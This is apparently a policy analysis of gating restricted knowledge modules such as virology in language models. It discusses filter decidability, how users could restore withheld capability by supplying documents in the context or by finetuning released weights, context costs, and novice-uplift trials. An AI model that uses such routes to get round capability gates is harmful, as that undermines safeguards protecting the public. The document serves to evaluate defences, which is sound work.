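Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter on its output exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result from Glukhov and colleagues, which lets the set of forbidden texts depend on what the reader can decode, whereas Amer and colleagues treat that set as fixed.

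The same reasoning applies to contexts. Context windows and lists of gated tasks are both finite. If the operator also fixes the model's random choices and the grader, it can decide whether a context breaks the rule by running the denied model and looking at the scores. The requirement as stated here is therefore decidable. The main obstacle is the 300 extra runs, and Ball and colleagues' result suggests that no shortcut will be reliable against every model. Their theorem on prompts covers only filters much faster than the model, so it doesn't apply to a check that runs the guarded model itself.

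Exact enforcement is also possible where a violation is an action that the software can detect and stop. An operating system can block a program from deleting a file, even though no general method can predict from a program's code whether it will ever try. Opening a restricted document is also such an action, so a rule about a document's origin can be exact, although a judgement of its contents cannot. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with controls on who can access which data and tools.

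For pasted text and the model's own reasoning, the operator has to accept some errors. Amer and colleagues show that their theorems set no minimum on the average error rate, so a filter can be very accurate on ordinary traffic. But an attacker does not send ordinary traffic. If a fraction $\alpha$ of requests comes from attackers and a fraction $\sigma$ of those succeed, the expected loss per request is at least

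$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest loss from one success. In the base-rate example $\alpha$ is 1 in 100,000 and $\sigma$ is 5%, which gives the five dangerous requests in 10 million, however few mistakes the filter makes with everyone else.

They recommend that a policy of this kind specify the pattern of use, the adversary, and the error rate it tolerates under those conditions. For a context gate, an operator might promise that testers with two weeks and access to any published document will lift the denied model above 50 in no more than 5% of attempts, and that the gate will block no more than one ordinary request in 1,000. The operator would have to retest that promise for every new model and every new combination of modules.

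## Whether a load-time gate is still worth its cost

No filter on the context will catch everything, so some denied users will be able to restore part of what the weight gate withholds. They would have to find suitable material, work out which parts matter, fit them into the context window and pay for the tokens. The harder these steps are, the more protection the gate still gives.

### The price of a full window

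Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). The model can read a million tokens at once, and CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, reports no surcharge for long inputs, so filling the window costs about $4. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* had already set the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000 on those earlier models.

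Further questions about the same material cost much less, because the server can reuse the KV cache. Franzen gives a price of $5 per million tokens to store a cache and $0.20 to read it again. A user who asks 100 questions about a million tokens of virology would pay $400 to resend the text each time, but only

$$\$5 + 99 \times \$0.20 = \$24.80$$

with a cache, if the questions follow one another quickly enough for the server to keep it. GPT-6 Astra costs more, at $10 per million input tokens according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, but even that is within the reach of almost anyone.

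The price of having a model read millions of tokens of virology would not deter someone who was seriously planning to cause harm, although the forum exchange about Roland and colleagues' work treated the need to read that much as an obstacle. At Opus 5.5's price, five million tokens cost $20, and all 40 million tokens that a GRAM module learned from would cost $160 to read once.

### How much of a subject fits

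The volume of text is more of an obstacle. A million-token window holds 2.5% of the text used to train one GRAM module, so a user would need 40 windows to cover it all, and nothing would carry over from one window to the next unless the model wrote notes. GRAM's training also sampled virology batches at three times their share of the data, so the module was trained on much of its text more than once.

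The gap would probably widen in a frontier model. Each restricted subject made up about 0.25% of GRAM's training data. The same share of a 10-trillion-token training set would be 25 billion tokens. A million-token window holds 0.004% of that, and reading it all once would cost $100,000. Few subjects have that much distinct text, so 25 billion tokens is an upper bound, but a module can learn from far more material than a prompt can hold.

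A user with one problem doesn't need the whole subject, though. Twenty papers of 10,000 tokens each fill a fifth of the window and cost $0.80 to read. The volume of literature is therefore a much weaker barrier to answering a particular question than to gaining broad competence in a field, provided that the user can pick the right twenty papers.

### Knowing which parts matter

The finetuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that having a model read documents costs far less than choosing them. The attack made two passes over 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, for a total of 305 million tokens. Opus 5.5 could read that collection once for about $610. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests, which include the collection, cost over $200,000. That sum also covered exam questions and other subjects, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but expert work clearly accounts for most of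 the expense.

The best evidence on what novices can do with a model comes from a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

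Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct materials about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to ask the right follow-up question.

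Participants who used more model tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells either. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per participant. At Opus 5.5's prices, 1.4 million tokens would cost $28 even if all of them were output.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models also date from mid-2025. Still, the results fit the view that expertise is the main barrier to replacing a module with a prompt. Volume is also a barrier for broad subjects, but money hardly matters.

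### The user who could read the document without a model

*Deep Ignorance* notes in a footnote that attackers could use search tools without a model. Likewise, someone who can find a virology paper and see why it matters could read it without pasting it into a model's prompt, so the ability the model regains from it would change little.

One objection is that a model may apply the document better or faster than its reader could. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. Novices had up to 13 hours to work on computer-based biology problems, with or without language models. Across eight sets of tasks, those with models had about four times the odds of answering correctly, with accuracy of over 17% compared with about 5% for those without. The novices without models could search the web, so access to published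 material was not enough for them to do as well.

The exception was a long virology design task for which every participant received the key paper. Novices with models scored 0.534 on it and those without scored 0.582, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had turned a search problem into a reading problem. This is what we would expect from the footnote, but the evidence is weak because the models did not automatically receive the paper, some refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions.

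These models also had whatever biology they learned in training, so the study can't show what a denied model would add. A direct test would give every novice the same papers and vary only the model. One group would have no model, one would have a denied model, and one would have an allowed model. If the first two groups did equally well, the footnote would be right about those papers.

The counterfactual argument also assumes that a model is mainly useful for explaining the document, but in cybersecurity the model can do the work too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to move 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, which would have taken a team of engineers weeks. This is a developer's account of a harmless task, but someone who can read a description of a software flaw in ten minutes may still need an agent to search a thousand programs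 for it overnight. A denied model that can follow the description is very useful to that person.

### A simple estimate

Suppose that a gate has the same effect $G$ on every would-be misuser who has no helpful context. A share $q$ of them can supply an adequate context, which restores a fraction $R$ of the withheld capability. The average effect that remains is

$$(1-q)\,G + q\,(1-R)\,G = (1-qR)\,G$$

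so the gate keeps $1-qR$ of its effect. If one misuser in five can supply a context with a recovery fraction of 0.7, the gate keeps $1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$. If nine in ten can supply one with a recovery fraction of 0.95, it keeps $1 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.145$.

Nobody knows $q$ or $R$ for a real gate, and $q$ could change suddenly. One virologist could raise $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9 by publishing a well-chosen set of papers with instructions, without making anyone else more expert. At $R = 0.7$, the gate would then keep 37% of its effect.

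The estimate also weights everyone equally, although some people are far more dangerous than others. The few who can supply the context may cause most of the harm, since they also know how to use the answer. Replacing $q$ with $s$, the share of the expected harm that comes from people who can supply the context, accounts for this. If the fifth of people who can supply it account for 80% of the harm, the gate keeps $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.44$ of its protective effect instead of 0.86.

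It is unclear whether $s$ is usually that high. Experts least need a model to explain a paper, which would lower $s$. But Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions and catch a model's mistakes, which would raise it. Zhang and colleagues compared their novices with experts who had only the internet, so they didn't measure how much a model would have helped the experts.

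Harm may not rise steadily with capability, either. In the earlier example, a textbook chapter raised a denied model's score from 30 to 58, while the allowed model scored 70. If a dangerous task requires a score of 50, the chapter restores all the capability a misuser needs and $R$ is effectively 1, but if the task requires 60, the denied model still falls short and $R$ is effectively 0.

### What the operator gives up

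A gate is worth having if the harm it still prevents is greater than its costs. If the gate keeps 0.86 of its effect after substitution, the harm it would prevent without substitution has to be more than about 1.2 times its costs. If it keeps 0.145, that harm has to be more than about seven times its costs.

The computing overhead is modest. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM with the same compute as an ordinary model. One active module adds 10% to the active MLP parameters of the 800M model, and all four add 40%. A server that holds all four stores about 197 million extra parameters, roughly a quarter of the original model's size.

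Adding modules may also reduce general ability somewhat. When Roland and colleagues varied the number of restricted story topics from 4 to 20, the compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88, as if the model had been trained on them with 12% less compute. Removal also became slightly less complete as they added topics. The restricted topics made up a fifth of the data in this test, far more than virology would in a real model's training data, so the loss at a frontier developer could be much smaller. But even a small loss would affect every user, including the great majority who never ask about virology.

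Engineering could be a bigger burden than computing. Roland and colleagues expect that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers might prefer to avoid. A developer would have to test each configuration it offered after training it to follow instructions, because the effect of that training on the separation is still unknown. Removal can also harm performance on ordinary science, as it did in Jin and colleagues' biology tests.

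Much of the remaining burden falls on legitimate users. Developers already impose a similar burden without gating any modules, by sending some requests to other models. Opus 5.5 hands some biology requests to the older Opus 5, according to Digital Trends, and most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Organisations can apply for verified access if this hinders their biology research.

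An operator should compare a gate with this routing. A rerouted request goes to a model that may be worse at everything. In one test described by Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a codebase in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20. A well-separated gate would withhold only the restricted subject, so a biologist would keep the newer model's general skills. But routing needs no new pretraining method, and the developer can change the routing rules in a day.

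Routing still relies on a classifier to recognise the request, and it removes no knowledge from either model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of users gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards then in place. If such users persuaded a model that had been denied virology knowledge to help them, they would still not get that knowledge.

False confidence is harder to quantify, and there seems to be no study of how often gates cause it. An operator who sees a perfect record of blocked modules may spend less on monitoring. Suppose that monitoring prevents half of the harm from misuse, and that a gate, after allowing for substitution, prevents 14.5%. If the two work independently, together they leave about 43% of the harm. If the operator trusts the gate and drops the monitoring, 85.5% remains, compared with 50% under monitoring alone.

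### Hosted and released models

The operator of a hosted model can combine the gate with monitoring. If a context that defeats the gate starts to circulate, the operator can block it, suspend accounts or retrain the module. The operator can also switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory that needs it. But it has to pay for identity checks and appeals for as long as the service runs.

A developer that releases weights deletes the module once and has no such running costs. But the vaccine laboratory also loses the capability, unless the developer gives it the module privately and accepts the risk of a leak. GRAM's main economic advantage also shrinks, because a public release needs only one configuration, which a single training run on filtered data can produce. GRAM would still make sense if the developer also hosted the complete version, or if many of the training documents had no labels.

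The gate is also easier to get around. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on hazardous biology, much better than earlier methods had achieved, but that attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. The shortage of good training data is a more serious obstacle, but it has to stop every skilled person who downloads the model, because anyone who gets past it can publish the finetuned weights. On a released model, $q$ therefore depends less on how many misusers are experts than on whether even one expert is willing to share finetuned weights.

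### Facts, procedures and long practice

A gate's value also depends on what the capability consists of. A user can easily paste a few published facts into a prompt, but describing a procedure takes more skill. Procedures are easier to restore when the user gets quick feedback, as in hacking.

A module trained on text can hold judgement drawn from many written cases, but little else that people gain from long practice. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had their safety classifiers off and all their biology available, so participants effectively had the access a gate would grant. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because video shows what healthy cells and careful handling look like. Denying someone a module prevents little harm if it would barely improve their success at the bench.

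Gates are poorly suited to dispositions, such as a tendency to produce insults. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its results with earlier attempts to filter toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to attack. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for behaviour that doesn't depend on such knowledge.

Nobody has measured the protection in the next table. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

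| Capability rests on | Gate on a hosted model | Module deleted before release |
|---|---|---|
| A few published facts | Weak, since users can paste them in | Weak, for the same reason |
| A large body of facts | Moderate, and stronger if the host monitors long uploads | Moderate until someone shares a good library or a finetuned copy |
| Procedures with quick feedback | Weak to moderate | Weak |
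| Procedures with slow or unclear feedback | Moderate to strong against novices | Moderate until an expert shares a working guide |
| Judgement from many written cases | Strong against novices, uncertain against experts | Strong until someone finetunes on enough cases |
| Manual skill | Little to withhold | Little to withhold |
| Disposition | Poor | Poor |

A virology gate on a hosted model seems worthwhile if the operator keeps its monitoring in place and most of the danger comes from people who could not assemble the context themselves. Deleting a cybersecurity module from a released model is harder to justify as protection against skilled attackers, who can find or write the missing descriptions, test the results at once and share whatever works. The deletion would still slow down less skilled attackers until someone shared a working replacement, and it takes little extra work if the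 developer has already trained the model in modules.
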